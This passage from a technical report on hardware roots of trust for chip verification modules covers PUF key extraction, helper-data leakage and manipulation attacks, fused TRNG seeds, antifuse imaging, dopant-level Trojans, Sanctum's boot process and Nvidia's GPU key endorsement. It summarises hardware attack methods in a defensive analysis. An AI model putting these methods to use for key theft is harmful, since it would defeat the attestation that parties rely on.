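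Together, the correction and the hash form a fuzzy extractor, a procedure that turns a noisy, imperfectly random reading into a stable, nearly uniform key. Dodis, Reyzin and Smith published the general theory in 2004. Delvaux calculates that a designer who wants a proof of security and uses universal hash functions, the best-understood kind, needs an input with 384 bits of min-entropy to get a 128-bit key, though 256 bits are enough for many applications. Practical designs often use an ordinary cryptographic hash function and treat it as ideal, which lowers the requirement to 128 bits.

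The result is a random string, but some cryptosystems need keys with more structure. RSA, for example, needs prime numbers. Delvaux describes two solutions. The chip can use the PUF key as a seed for generating the real key pair, or use it to encrypt a key that comes from somewhere else. The second option does not protect against a fab or vendor that supplied that key.

### What the helper data gives away

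Anyone may read W, and it contains information about X. For each of the 2ᵏ codewords there is exactly one reading that would have produced the same W. An attacker who sees W therefore knows that X is on a list of 2ᵏ candidates, when there were 2ⁿ before. In terms of min-entropy, the loss is at most n − k bits:

remaining min-entropy ≥ min-entropy of X − (n − k)

This holds whatever pattern the PUF's bits have. (Strictly, the left side is an average over the possible helper data.) Strong error correction needs codewords that are far apart, so there are few of them, k is small and the loss is large. A noisier PUF therefore loses more secrecy and needs more cells.

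A typical design for a 10% error rate combines two codes. The chip first groups its cells in fives and uses the repetition code. A group fails if three or more of its cells are wrong, which happens with probability 0.86%. A BCH code, one of a common family of error-correcting codes, then corrects the failed groups. One such code has length 255, carries 131 bits and corrects 18 errors. On average about two of the 255 groups fail, and more than 18 fail about once in 10¹¹ to 10¹² readings.

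The design uses 5 × 255 = 1,275 cells, and the two codes together carry 131 bits, so the helper data may reveal up to 1,144 bits. Whether enough remains depends on the cells:

| | Perfect cells | Cells that give 1 with probability 0.536 |
|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy per cell | 1 bit | 0.9 bits |
| Min-entropy of 1,275 cells | 1,275 bits | about 1,147 bits |
| Most that the helper data can reveal | 1,144 bits | 1,144 bits |
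| Guaranteed remainder | 131 bits | about 3 bits |

With perfect cells, 131 bits are just enough for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Such a key needs only about 128 bits of unpredictability, because the best known general attack on the curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps even if the key is fully random. If the share of cells giving a 1 rises from 50% to 53.6%, a smaller bias than several in the previous section, almost the whole guarantee is lost. On the Arduino boards of Wang and colleagues, 62.7% of cells gave a 1 and the estimated min-entropy was 0.65 bits per cell. At that rate, 1,275 cells contain about 828 bits of min-entropy, fewer than the helper data could reveal, so the bound guarantees no unpredictability.

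The failure rate is just as sensitive. At a bit error rate of 15%, the same two codes fail about once in 15,000 readings, and at 20% about once in six. These figures also assume that cells flip independently, but Imam and colleagues found that errors came in clusters, so real chips would probably do worse. A module for a hot server needs a stronger code, and therefore even better cells or more of them.

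Suh and colleagues' processor is an early example of how the budget can go wrong. It took 255 bits from an arbiter PUF and used a BCH code that carries 63 bits and corrects 30 errors. They calculated that correction would fail 2.4 times in a million at an error rate of 4.8%. Their helper data was a syndrome, a string of n − k = 192 bits that describes how far a reading is from a codeword. They subtracted 192 from 255 and concluded that an attacker had only one chance in 2⁶³ of guessing the secret. Delvaux proves that the syndrome method and six others, including code-offset, lose exactly the same amount of min-entropy with the same linear code.

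That subtraction assumes 255 bits of min-entropy. On the test chips Suh and colleagues cite, two chips' readings differed in only 23% of positions. If every position is equally biased, each one has about 0.2 bits of min-entropy, or 52 in total, which is too little for the bound to guarantee that any remains after the subtraction. They did point out that a symmetrical layout would raise the difference to 50%.

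### How pessimistic is the bound?

The three-bit guarantee is a worst case that assumes the helper data reveals as much as possible, so an attacker may need far more than eight guesses to find the key. Delvaux derives exactly how many bits remain secret with a repetition code when the cells lean the same way and are otherwise independent. For a group of five cells from the example, the formula gives 0.82 bits, while the general bound guarantees only 0.5. The 255 groups then have about 208 bits in total. The BCH code can reveal at most 124 of those, which leaves at least 84 bits, still too few for a key that should last.

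The general bound holds for any PUF, but the tighter figure depends on a model of how the cells behave. Delvaux also covers a model in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same value, but presents both models as proofs of concept. A fab that knows of a pattern outside the model could do better at guessing the key than the calculation allows.

With a strong enough bias, the helper data does give away the key. Maes, van der Leest and colleagues analyse this leakage in *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* (2015), and in the extended version (2016) Maes and colleagues state that helper data fully discloses the key if the PUF's entropy is too low. Suppose that 90% of a chip's cells give a 1. An attacker who has never touched the chip can write down a string of 1,275 ones, which matches the true reading in about 90% of positions. This is as good as a reading with a 10% error rate, which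 the code was designed to correct, so the attacker can feed the string and the public helper data to the decoder and get the key.

### Removing bias

A designer can remove the bias before applying the code. The oldest method comes from John von Neumann in 1951. The chip takes its cells in pairs, keeps the first bit of every 01 and 10, and discards every 00 and 11. If each cell gives 1 with probability p, both 01 and 10 have probability p(1 − p), so each remaining bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The helper data lists the pairs to keep but doesn't reveal whether a pair was 01 or 10.

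This is wasteful, because even unbiased cells give only one bit for every four cells. Delvaux reports that Maes and colleagues improved the yield by keeping both bits of each chosen pair. This doesn't reduce secrecy when a repetition code follows, because the code's helper data already reveals which bits are equal. They also searched the discarded pairs for 0011 and 1100, and then a third time for longer patterns. With three passes, the chip uses about 83% of unbiased cells and 71% of cells that give a 1 with probability 0.62.

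In the index-based method of Yu and Devadas, the chip first picks a secret bit at random, then looks through a small group of cells for a reliable one with that value and publishes that cell's position. A later version uses several cells per secret bit.

Delvaux compared how many cells each approach needs for a 128-bit key that fails at most once in a million readings. The error rate is about 10% for unbiased cells and falls as the bias grows.

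| Probability of a 1 | Code-offset alone, general bound | Code-offset alone, tighter bound | Index-based | Von Neumann, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,270 | 1,270 | 1,778 | 2,418 |
| 0.54 | 12,750 | 1,530 | 1,778 | 2,471 |
| 0.62 | no suitable code | 5,100 | 2,032 | 2,675 |
| 0.66 | no suitable code | 13,005 | 2,040 | 2,971 |
| 0.90 | no suitable code | not given | 12,240 | 10,212 |

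Under the general bound, the search found no suitable code even at a probability of 0.56. With the tighter bound, a designer can skip debiasing as long as the probability stays between about 0.42 and 0.58. Outside that range, debiasing saves a great many cells. *A trivial debiasing scheme for Helper Data Systems* (Skoric, 2016) reports another method that outperforms the one-pass and two-pass von Neumann schemes. These cell counts are all small compared with the hundreds of thousands of cells in an ordinary memory, so a designer who knows about the bias can accommodate it. However, the methods assume that cells are independent, and none removes patterns such as the stripes found in some memories.

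A chip should also go through enrolment only once. Each enrolment starts from a slightly different reading, so someone who compares many sets of helper data can work out which cells are unstable. In a biased memory this is a clue to their values, because cells with the less common value are less stable on average. Several papers claim that a protocol can safely release new helper data at every use, but Delvaux shows that this causes extra leakage. If two states each want to run an enrolment, they would do better to attend the same one. A version of the von Neumann method allows repeated enrolment, but it needs many more cells.

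### Making the cells steadier

Error correction reduces the key's secrecy, so it helps to start with fewer errors. The simplest way is to read each cell several times and take the majority value. Delvaux calculates that voting at enrolment alone can cut later errors by about 30%, because the reference no longer contains chance flips. Voting at each later start helps further and needs no helper data that an attacker could read or change. But a cell that is equally likely to read 0 or 1 still gives a random result however often the chip reads it. Voting also can't correct for a change in temperature, which pushes all the readings in the same direction.

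Discarding unstable cells, as Imam and colleagues did with their mask, is more effective. Bhargava and Mai built a 65 nm chip whose key generator discarded so many cells that it was reliable without an error-correcting code. But discarding cells this way amplifies bias. If more cells produce 1 than 0, the imbalance is even greater among the most stable ones.

The cells must also stay stable, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports that the selected cells had flip rates of 1% at 25 °C, 1.33% at 40 to 80 °C and 1.67% after ageing. With a strict enough selection threshold, no block had more than one error, which a simple Hamming code can correct. But the ageing lasted only five hours, so the result is weak evidence for a server that runs for years.

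*ASCH-PUF* (2023) describes a harsher test. The researchers kept two chips, with 4,096 PUF bits each, at 150 °C and 1.4 volts for 96 hours, which they equate with several years of normal use, then checked them at 125 °C and a low voltage. In one of the design's two modes, they had to mask 24% of the bits to see no errors at the start, and never more than 26% later. Two chips are a small sample, but this is better evidence for hot hardware than a room-temperature test. The design uses its own circuit, so the result doesn't carry over to ordinary SRAM.

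Burn-in changes the cells themselves. The chip or a tester stresses each cell to increase the existing mismatch between its transistors. *FIUSE* (Cortés, Faour and colleagues) mentions a version that uses hot-carrier injection, in which fast electrons lodge in a transistor's oxide and shift its threshold. The paper objects that such methods need either custom memory cells or tightly controlled conditions.

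FIUSE, their own 2026 design, is for tiny chips that have no non-volatile memory and so cannot store helper data. It reads a block of SRAM many times at each start and uses the majority value of each cell directly as the secret. In a simulation based on data from 450,000 real 65 nm memory cells, a 128-bit secret still came out wrong 45% of the time, even with 81 readings per start. A single cell near the balance point can make the whole secret wrong, and most groups of 128 cells contain one.

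The manufacturer can test the chips and throw away the worst. For a 16-bit secret, keeping the best 60% of chips reduced the failure rate from 6.6% to 0.0017%, but longer secrets benefited much less. Cortés and colleagues still found that FIUSE did better than an earlier scheme that stored no data and rebuilt its helper data at every start. There is no reason to accept such failure rates in a verification module, since the helper data in the worked example takes up only 160 bytes.

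### Attacks that change the helper data

Helper data need not be secret, but an attacker who can alter it may be able to recover the key. The attacker makes a small change, restarts the chip several times and counts how often it fails to produce the right key. *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions* (2019) lists several published attacks that estimate failure rates this way, some of which also measure the chip's power consumption.

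Masks are easy to attack. Suppose the helper data lists the positions of the cells in use, and the attacker replaces one position with that of a discarded neighbour. The key comes out as before if the two cells have the same value, but if they differ, the decoder has one more error to correct and fails more often. The attacker can make this difference easier to see by deliberately adding other errors, so that the decoder is already close to its limit. Delvaux explains that repeating this across the memory reveals which cells have the same value. The attacker then knows the whole reading except whether every bit is inverted, and can try both versions.

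Attackers can manipulate other helper data in similar ways. Some chips store an error rate for each cell so that the decoder can give reliable cells more weight. An attacker can set chosen rates to 50%, which makes the decoder ignore those cells. In Delvaux's example, four such changes reveal a codeword that carries four secret bits. Some ring-oscillator designs store a formula for how speed varies across the chip and subtract it from their measurements. An attacker can change the formula to describe a steep slope, which outweighs the random differences and makes most of the output bits predictable.

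The plain code-offset method is more resistant. Flipping a bit of W has the same effect as an error in the corresponding cell, so an attacker can learn how unstable the cell is but not directly what it contains. Delvaux also looked for ways to search each block of the key separately and found none for linear codes, which nearly all designs use. If the chip skipped the final hash and used the decoded bits directly as its key, an attacker could add a codeword to W and change the key by a known amount.

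A chip that signs messages is more exposed than one that only checks its own software at start-up. The start-up check shows an attacker only whether the key is right, but a signature made with a wrong key also lets the attacker test guesses about that key.

The standard defence is to authenticate the helper data. Delvaux describes a scheme by Boyen and colleagues in which the chip, at enrolment, hashes the recovered secret together with the helper data and stores the result. At each start it repeats the calculation and stops if the two values differ. Any change to the helper data then causes a failure, whatever the cells contain, so the attacker learns nothing by counting failures. A simpler scheme stores only a hash of the key, but then some changes pass and others fail depending on what the cells contain, which is enough for the attack to work.

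*Lightweight (Reverse) Fuzzy Extractor with Multiple Referenced PUF Responses* (2018) says that with such a check a manipulation attack will always fail, because an attacker who doesn't know the PUF's response cannot compute a valid hash. Delvaux cautions that with some types of helper data, an attacker might force the chip to recover a value the attacker already knows, and could then compute a matching hash. The code-offset method with a hash check is provably safe against this, as long as the hash behaves ideally. But the chip can check the hash only after it has run the decoder on the altered data, so someone with measuring equipment could observe the decoding.

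A digital signature closes that gap. In a scheme by Tuyls and colleagues, a trusted party signs the helper data at enrolment, and the chip checks the signature before it uses the data. The chip must keep the public key in memory that an attacker cannot rewrite. Rival states have no common trusted party, but each could sign the helper data, and the chip could require both signatures.

An attacker can still overwrite the helper data to stop the chip from producing its key. Because the data is public, each party to an agreement can keep a copy and restore it.

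## Generating the key from noise and storing it

A PUF needs error correction because the chip has to measure its secret again at every start. The main alternative is to generate a random seed once with a TRNG and store it in one-time programmable memory. The chip then derives the same key pair from the seed at each later start.

### From noise to a stored seed

An SRAM PUF works best when the mismatch in each cell is large, so that noise rarely changes the result, but a TRNG needs a mismatch near zero, so that noise determines the result every time. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a 2013 conference paper by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, describes Intel's generator for its Ivy Bridge processors, which uses two cross-coupled inverters, much like an SRAM cell, with adaptive feedback to keep them balanced. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a TRNG made of several ring oscillators.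 A ring-oscillator TRNG uses the tiny random changes in timing from one cycle to the next, whereas a ring-oscillator PUF compares average speeds.

The chip generates its key in four steps:

1. It collects raw noise bits and checks that they vary enough.
2. It condenses them into a seed with a cryptographic function, which removes any bias if there are enough raw bits.
3. It writes the seed into fuses or antifuses. Writing an antifuse breaks through a thin oxide, as in the oxide PUF, but here the chip chooses which ones to break.
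4. It derives the private key d from the seed, computes the public key Q = dG and sends out only Q.

A curious fab could see the seed through the chip's test circuits. Most chips contain a debug port and scan chains, which are extra wiring that lets a tester shift out the contents of internal storage. If either is active while the seed exists, the tester can copy the seed. Apple says its root key is not available through debugging interfaces. Intel left scan chains and test ports out of its generator, according to the documents that Becker and colleagues cite.

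Leaving debug features out of a chip is safer than disabling them with a setting. In a public contest to extract a secret from the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, Aedan Cullen got the chip to start with debugging enabled even though its fuses were set to disable it.

The production tester, the machine that checks each new chip, is another risk. It may supply the software that tells the chip to generate and write its seed, and malicious software could send out a copy of the seed. The tester could also generate the seed itself and have the chip store it, which amounts to key injection. The memory looks the same afterwards in all these cases. Finally, anyone who obtains the chip later can try to read the memory under a microscope.

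### Apple's identifier and Intel's two keys

The Secure Enclave is a separate security processor in iPhones and other Apple devices, and its root key is called the UID. Apple says that, starting with the A9 generation of chips, the Secure Enclave's own TRNG generates the UID during manufacture and software running entirely inside the Secure Enclave writes it to the fuses, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see or store it. For earlier chips, Apple says only that the UID is random and fused in at manufacture, so a machine outside the chip may have generated it.

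The Secure Enclave's operating system cannot read the UID either. It can have a hardware unit encrypt or sign with keys derived from the UID, but those keys stay inside the unit. A second root key, the GID, is the same in every chip of a given model, so it cannot come from each chip's own TRNG.

This is a good design against a curious fab if the factory ran the software Apple describes. States relying on a similar module would need evidence that its factory ran the described software, and they can't get that evidence from the finished chip.

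Intel's SGX, the enclave technology in many of its processors, has two root keys. According to older Intel documents summarised in Heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX* (2024), Intel generates a Root Provisioning Key for each processor, burns it into fuses and keeps a copy in a hardware security module in a protected data centre. Intel also burns in a Root Seal Key but keeps no copy of it.

The provisioning key lets Intel recognise its own processors. According to *TEE*, a set of slides by an Intel engineer (Anati, 2016), a processor uses this key to prove its identity to Intel's server. The server then registers the public key that the processor will use for attestation. Anyone with Intel's copy of the provisioning key could try to pass off a fake processor as a real one. The seal key mainly encrypts data that an enclave saves for later, so Intel doesn't need to know it.

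Intel says on a support page that it generates the seal key at random, burns it into the processor and then removes "all traces" of it from its systems. The key must therefore have been on those systems for a time, and a backup or a compromised tester could have kept a copy. Apple claims that nobody outside the chip ever had the UID, which is a stronger assurance.

It is unclear how much of this arrangement is still in use. Heise reports that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the provisioning key. For current Xeon servers, Intel runs a service that registers platform root keys, which all the processors in one machine share.

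In August 2024 Mark Ermolov of the Russian company Positive Technologies announced that he had read the provisioning key from an Intel processor, and that the seal key was compromised too. The processor was a discontinued low-cost Celeron. Ermolov had physical access to it and used flaws for which, according to Intel, patches had been available since 2017. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* adds that the extracted keys were still encrypted and that an attacker could not decrypt them. This makes the result much less serious than the announcement suggests, but Heise doesn't mention it.

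### Reading antifuses under a microscope

Chip makers have long sold antifuses as very secure storage. The broken oxide is too thin to see with an ordinary electron microscope. By one estimate, imaging the cells of a 256-bit key one at a time with a more powerful one would cost more than half a million dollars.

*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to extract data from antifuses. The team, from the security company IOActive, entered the RP2350 contest. They imaged many antifuses at once with a technique that engineers normally use to find faults in chips. After about a day of preparation, which destroys the chip, they recovered information on 4,096 bits in about an hour. The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for about $200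 an hour.

The cells sit in pairs, and the image shows only whether at least one cell in a pair holds a 1, so imaging did not recover every bit separately. If a 256-bit seed filled both cells of 128 pairs, the image would show that about a quarter of the pairs hold two 0s. Each of the other 96 would have three possible values, leaving about 3⁹⁶, or 2¹⁵², candidate seeds.

The result is worse for a typical product. The RP2350 sets access permissions for a whole page of memory at a time, so designers often put one key in a page and leave the rest blank. The second cell of each pair then holds a 0, so the image reveals the entire key.

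Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* (2025) says the team "(almost)" demonstrated extraction, presumably because of the pairs. It recommends storing a 1 and a 0 in every pair, ordered according to the secret bit, so that all pairs look the same. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest the same defence but think a refined attack could probably defeat it. Raspberry Pi advises guarding against such an attack by storing a larger block of data in this form and hashing it to get the key.

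The team tested only one antifuse design, on a 40 nm chip. They expect the method to work on many others because it relies on the basic physics of antifuses. That is plausible but unproven. The designer of a verification module should still assume that a well-equipped state can read its antifuses. Destroying the chip in the process might not expose the theft, since the state could load the key into a computer that answers in the module's place.

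### A stored key or a PUF

The RP2350 result favours PUFs, but a stored key has practical advantages:

| | Seed in one-time memory | Weak PUF |
|---|---|---|
| When the power is off | The seed remains in the memory | There is no stored key, only the mismatches between transistors |
| Errors | Rare; ordinary memory error correction is enough | Often 5% to 20% of bits, so the chip needs a strong code |
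| Public helper data | None | Usually needed, and the chip must authenticate it |
| Unpredictability | The chip can collect more noise until it has enough | Limited by the number of cells and their bias |
| Ageing | Little effect on a written seed | The error rate rises over the years |
| Replacing the key | Possible if blank cells remain | Any new key comes from the same cells |

Bellemare rejects generating signing keys with a TRNG and storing them in fuses because an attacker can image the fuses. Fuses also make a tamper response harder to build, since the chip cannot restore a blown fuse or antifuse. At best it could blow the remaining ones, which takes power. Zonenberg and colleagues note that especially sensitive products keep their keys in battery-backed SRAM, which a tamper alarm can erase.

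The PUF's advantage applies mainly when the chip is switched off. While the chip runs, either kind of key is present in its circuits. Three of the four winning entries in the RP2350 contest, including Cullen's, disturbed the chip's power supply or shone a laser at it until it ran forbidden code or opened its debug port, without examining the memory cells. A PUF key could be vulnerable to similar attacks if software can reach it. Some PUFs also store their bits in broken oxide, so they may be vulnerable to imaging as well.

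A designer can combine a PUF with a stored key. Intel patents describe fuses that hold only an encrypted key, which the chip decrypts with a key from its PUF. Someone who images the fuses gets only ciphertext. The chip still needs helper data for the PUF, but its seed can come from the TRNG, so the seed is not limited to the randomness in the PUF cells. This extra protection seems worth the added complexity for a module that must work for years in a hot server.

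### A random number generator with few possible outputs

The discussion so far assumes that the fab builds the chip as designed. Becker and colleagues showed how a malicious fab could make a TRNG predictable without adding any transistors or wires. They altered a design derived from Intel's Ivy Bridge generator, working with layouts and simulations. They did not report manufacturing a chip or suggest that Intel's processors contain such a change.

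The last stage of the generator holds two 128-bit values, K and c. To produce a random number r, it adds 1 to c and encrypts the result with the standard cipher AES, using K as the key:

r = AES_K(c)

New noise regularly changes both K and c, so an attacker normally has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing r. The Trojan fixes all 128 bits of K and all but n bits of c at values the attacker chose, which leaves only 2ⁿ possible values of r, and the attacker can list them.

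Becker and colleagues tested n = 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible outputs. If a module used one such output as its seed, an ordinary desktop computer could probably check every candidate against the public key in about a day.

The fab can fix a bit at 0 or 1 by changing the flip-flop that stores it. Each flip-flop has 32 transistors, and the Trojan alters four of them, two for the output and two for its inverse. The fab swaps the type of dopant in part of each of the four. In each pair, one transistor then becomes a permanent connection to the supply voltage or to ground, and the other can no longer conduct. The remaining 28 transistors still switch, so the power consumption looks similar. With n = 32, the Trojan affects 224 flip-flops, or 896 transistors.

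The generator tests itself each time it starts. It replaces the noise with a known sequence, computes a 32-bit checksum of four outputs and compares it with a stored value. The altered generator produces wrong outputs, but the attacker can simulate a few billion choices of the fixed bits to find one that still gives the right checksum. A much longer checksum would make this search impractical, though a malicious fab could also tamper with the self-test.

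Intel left out test ports, which protects the seed from a curious fab but also helps hide the Trojan. An auditor cannot inspect K and c directly and must rely on the self-test and the final output.

The altered generator also passed NIST's full set of statistical tests, because AES turns even very similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated. A search for repeats would have worked better. The altered generator has only 2³² possible outputs, so the first repeat should come after about 80,000 numbers, while a sound 128-bit generator would practically never repeat. In general, if a generator has 2ⁿ possible outputs, an auditor needs to collect about 2^(n/2) of them to find a repeat, while an attacker needs up to 2ⁿ guesses to find the right one. This favours the auditor, but the auditor must be able to collect many outputs from the module, and a differently designed Trojan might avoid repeats.

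Becker and colleagues also altered the doping of two gates in a cipher circuit to leak its key. The change made the circuit's power consumption depend on the data without changing any logical output. In simulation, someone who knew the pattern could recover the key from power measurements. This kind of Trojan could threaten a PUF key as much as a stored one.

### Can an inspector see the doping?

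Inspectors usually look for an altered circuit by removing a chip's layers one by one, photographing each and comparing the pictures with the design. This reliably reveals added wires and transistors, but the dopant Trojan leaves the metal and polysilicon layers as designed, so the pictures match. Many other tests compare a suspect chip with a "golden" chip known to be clean, but if inspectors cannot recognise the Trojan, they cannot certify a golden chip. Becker and colleagues conceded that special equipment might identify the dopants, but thought using it on millions of small transistors was impractical.

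They were too pessimistic about inspection. A year later, Sugawara and colleagues examined a real chip that used altered doping to hide its function (*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, 2014). They found that an electron microscope could distinguish all the relevant combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. The inspector has to image the layer where the wires meet the transistors, and the team estimated that this takes at most 16 times as many pictures as imaging a metal layer. The method relies on the same electrical effect that exposed the RP2350's antifuses.

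Dopant Trojans can therefore be detected, but detecting them is expensive. The inspection destroys the chip, so the parties can examine only a sample and must infer that the modules they install match it.

A TRNG with one-time memory can keep a key from a curious fab, but the parties still have to trust the fab to build the generator as designed. They don't have to trust it as much if they add their own random seeds after manufacture.

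## Who vouches for the public key

A PUF or a TRNG can keep a private key secret, but neither can prove that a public key belongs to a genuine chip, because anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop. Somebody therefore has to endorse the chip's public key, and everyone who later checks the chip's reports relies on that endorsement.

A dishonest endorser can fake a verification module without stealing a key from any chip. It can generate a new key pair on an ordinary computer, endorse the public key, and run a program that answers challenges as a module would. The program's reports pass all the usual checks, even if the PUFs in the real modules work perfectly.

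### Sanctum

The Sanctum processor, designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a good example because its designers published the whole process, from the PUF to the signed software. In *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor* (2018), Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas wrote that they knew of no earlier published processor that turned a PUF reading into a public and private key pair. The older AEGIS processor used its PUF for a symmetric key, which both the chip and the person checking it must know.

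Sanctum's PUF has 256 or 512 pairs of ring oscillators, and each pair gives one PUF bit. A bit is more reliable when the two oscillators' counts are further apart, because noise rarely reverses a large difference.

At enrolment the TRNG supplies a 128-bit secret, s, and the chip computes its helper data:

b = As + e

Here e is the string of PUF bits, and A is a public table of random bits with one row for each oscillator pair. Addition means XOR, so each bit of b is the XOR of one PUF bit and the bits of s that the corresponding row of A selects.

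When the chip later restarts, it measures the oscillators again and keeps only the 128 most reliable bits. These bits give 128 equations in the 128 unknown bits of s, which the chip solves by Gaussian elimination. A random set of such equations has a unique solution 29% of the time, so the chip tries about 3.5 sets on average.

Suppose s is 10, the rows of A are 11, 01 and 10, and the PUF bits are 0, 1 and 1. Then b is 110. If the third pair later shows a small difference, the chip ignores that pair's bit. The first two equations give s₁ + s₂ = 1 and s₂ = 0, so the chip still recovers s as 10, whether or not the third bit has flipped.

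This is the code-offset method with a random code. Such codes are normally impractical to decode, but the chip can do it because it measures which bits are reliable. It repeats this measurement each time it starts and never stores the result, so an attacker who reads b doesn't learn which bits are reliable. Herder and colleagues, who devised the method, call it a trapdoor computational fuzzy extractor. "Computational" means that its security depends on a problem being hard to solve, as in elliptic-curve cryptography.

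Once it has s, the program in the chip's boot ROM (read-only memory that always runs first) does the following:

1. It hashes s and derives the device's key pair for Ed25519, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme.
2. It hashes the boot image, the software it is about to start, and combines this hash with the device's private key to derive a second key pair.
3. It uses the device's private key to sign the hash of the boot image and the second public key.
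4. It erases the device's private key, blocks access to the PUF until the next reset, and starts the software.

The software signs all later reports with the second key. If someone alters the boot image, the chip derives a different second key, so malicious software can leak its own key but not the device's. The device's private key exists only briefly at each start, before any replaceable software runs.

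Regenerating the keys takes little extra code or time. The boot program takes about 75 kilobytes, compared with 53 for a version that makes a new random key at every start. Lebedev and colleagues also designed a ROM of only 1.5 kilobytes, which loads the rest of the boot program from ordinary storage and checks its hash. In their simulation of a 1 GHz processor, start-up took less than 2.4 seconds, including 2.35 seconds to erase a gigabyte of memory, so regenerating the keys and signing the boot image took at most about 0.05 seconds.

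The evidence for the PUF itself is thinner. They tested it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can rewire after manufacture. They read 512 oscillator pairs 1,024 times over several hours, at about 22 °C. About 1% of the pairs were unreliable, and the 90% with the largest differences showed no errors. The chip needs only 128 good bits, so this leaves a comfortable margin at room temperature. For the temperature range of a car, they cite earlier work that recommends 450 pairs. Four boards gave clearly different readings, but four are too few to estimate min-entropy.

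Sanctum also depends on its TRNG, because the secret s comes from the TRNG and the PUF only hides it. A dopant Trojan in the TRNG, like the one Becker and colleagues designed, would expose the key however good the PUF was. The two largest versions of Sanctum's TRNG passed 108 and 114 of 114 statistical tests, but this doesn't rule out such a Trojan, since their generator passed NIST's tests with the Trojan in it.

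Lebedev and colleagues rule out such changes by assumption. Their manufacturer is curious, but it "follows the specification for constructing the PUF and CPU without introducing backdoors" and endorses only chips with the correct boot program. Under these conditions, the PUF prevents the maker from forging the reports of a chip it has already sold. The maker could still endorse a software imitation at any time, so rival states have to limit its power to endorse new keys.

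### Enrolment on the production line

When a chip like Sanctum is enrolled, the tester should receive only the public key and the helper data. The maker then signs the public key. But an ordinary production tester has much wider access, and might copy the raw PUF reading through scan chains or a debug port. In Sanctum, any program that gained access to the PUF's registers before the boot ROM blocked them could also copy the reading.

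One raw reading is enough to get the key. The helper data is public, so anyone who has the reading can run the chip's recovery procedure on a laptop.

In this respect a PUF is more demanding than a TRNG. A TRNG's seed doesn't exist until the chip generates it, so it is enough to close the test path just beforehand. A PUF's mismatches exist as soon as the fab has made the transistors. A tester could read them on Monday, close the path, and let the chip go through enrolment on Tuesday in front of witnesses. Monday's reading and Tuesday's helper data would still give the private key. Blowing a fuse to close the path doesn't help if the tester has already kept a reading. (PUFs based on broken oxide are an exception, since their bits don't exist yet.)

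The safest design therefore has no path from the raw PUF bits to the outside at any stage. Sanctum achieves this for software. When the boot ROM finishes with the PUF, it sets a latch that replaces the PUF's output with all ones. Only a reset clears the latch, and after a reset the boot ROM runs first again. This works as long as no test circuit bypasses the latch.

Closing the path makes quality control harder, because engineers need raw readings to estimate error rates and bias. They could take these from a special version of the chip, made on the same production line with an extra connection and never sold. Alternatively, each chip could contain a small circuit that outputs only totals, such as the number of ones. For the 1,275 cells in the earlier example, that number reveals at most about 10 bits of information. Totals would not reveal patterns such as stripes, so the parties would still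 need the special version to look for them.

Outsiders can check that the path is closed in several ways, though none is conclusive:

- They can search the published design for any connection between the PUF and the test circuits. This tells them nothing about what the fab actually built.
- They can take finished chips and try to read the PUF through every port, including while disturbing the power supply. Failure is weak evidence, as Cullen's attack on the RP2350 showed.
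- They can photograph the layers of some chips and compare the wiring with the design. They can also compare the boot ROM with the published program. Sanctum's smallest ROM holds only about 12,500 bits, few enough to check every one, while the full boot program has about 600,000.

Aarne and Petrie recommend that someone other than the manufacturer test the chips, and that chips be assigned to testing facilities at random. A fab that left a path open would then not know who would examine which chip. But each additional tester could also use an open path, so independent testing does not replace a design without such a path.

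A curious manufacturer could also repeat enrolment to learn more about the PUF, so Sanctum uses a fuse to prevent this. The boot program picks s only if the fuse is intact, then waits until somebody blows it. Once the fuse is blown, the program will only recover the existing key. On the FPGA, the manufacturer had to blow the fuse through the debug port, which is another reason to examine what that port can access.

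### How Nvidia endorses its GPUs

For AI accelerators on sale today, the same company usually handles the key and vouches for it. According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the public key, and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacture. A key generated and kept inside the chip would have had no copies to destroy, so this one presumably existed on factory equipment for a time, like Intel's seal key.

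For the newer Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private key that the company fuses into the chip at manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host computer. That promise covers the finished GPU but leaves open whether the GPU or a factory machine generated the key.

Nertney also writes that the H100 disables JTAG, a standard debug port, in confidential mode. This protects a customer's data, but a production tester works on the chip long before any customer turns that mode on.

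Nvidia certifies the public key that matches the fused private key. At each full reset, the GPU derives a separate attestation key, and the fused key signs a certificate for it. The attestation key then signs the GPU's reports. A customer can send a report to Nvidia's attestation service, which checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia and compares the GPU's firmware with Nvidia's reference values.

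The service also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, Nvidia runs the server that supplies the revocation status. Intel's attestation service can check a GPU's report with a local verifier instead of forwarding it to Nvidia, but the verifier still gets the reference values and the certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that keeps copies of this data on the customer's premises, even on an isolated network. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use the product.

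This arrangement is sensible for a company that rents GPUs and already trusts Nvidia, but between rival states it gives one company too much power. Nvidia, or a government that can give it orders, could endorse an imitation or revoke the certificates of a data centre that follows the rules. An outsider would also struggle to audit the system. There are no public specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how it works from scattered sources.

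The endorsement key is another target. For the switch trays that connect GPUs, Nvidia certifies device keys through certificate authorities at its manufacturing facilities. These are certified by an authority at headquarters, which is certified by a common root. Even if every tray had a PUF, anyone who stole a facility's signing key could endorse any number of imitations until Nvidia noticed and revoked the key.

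### GPU memory as a PUF

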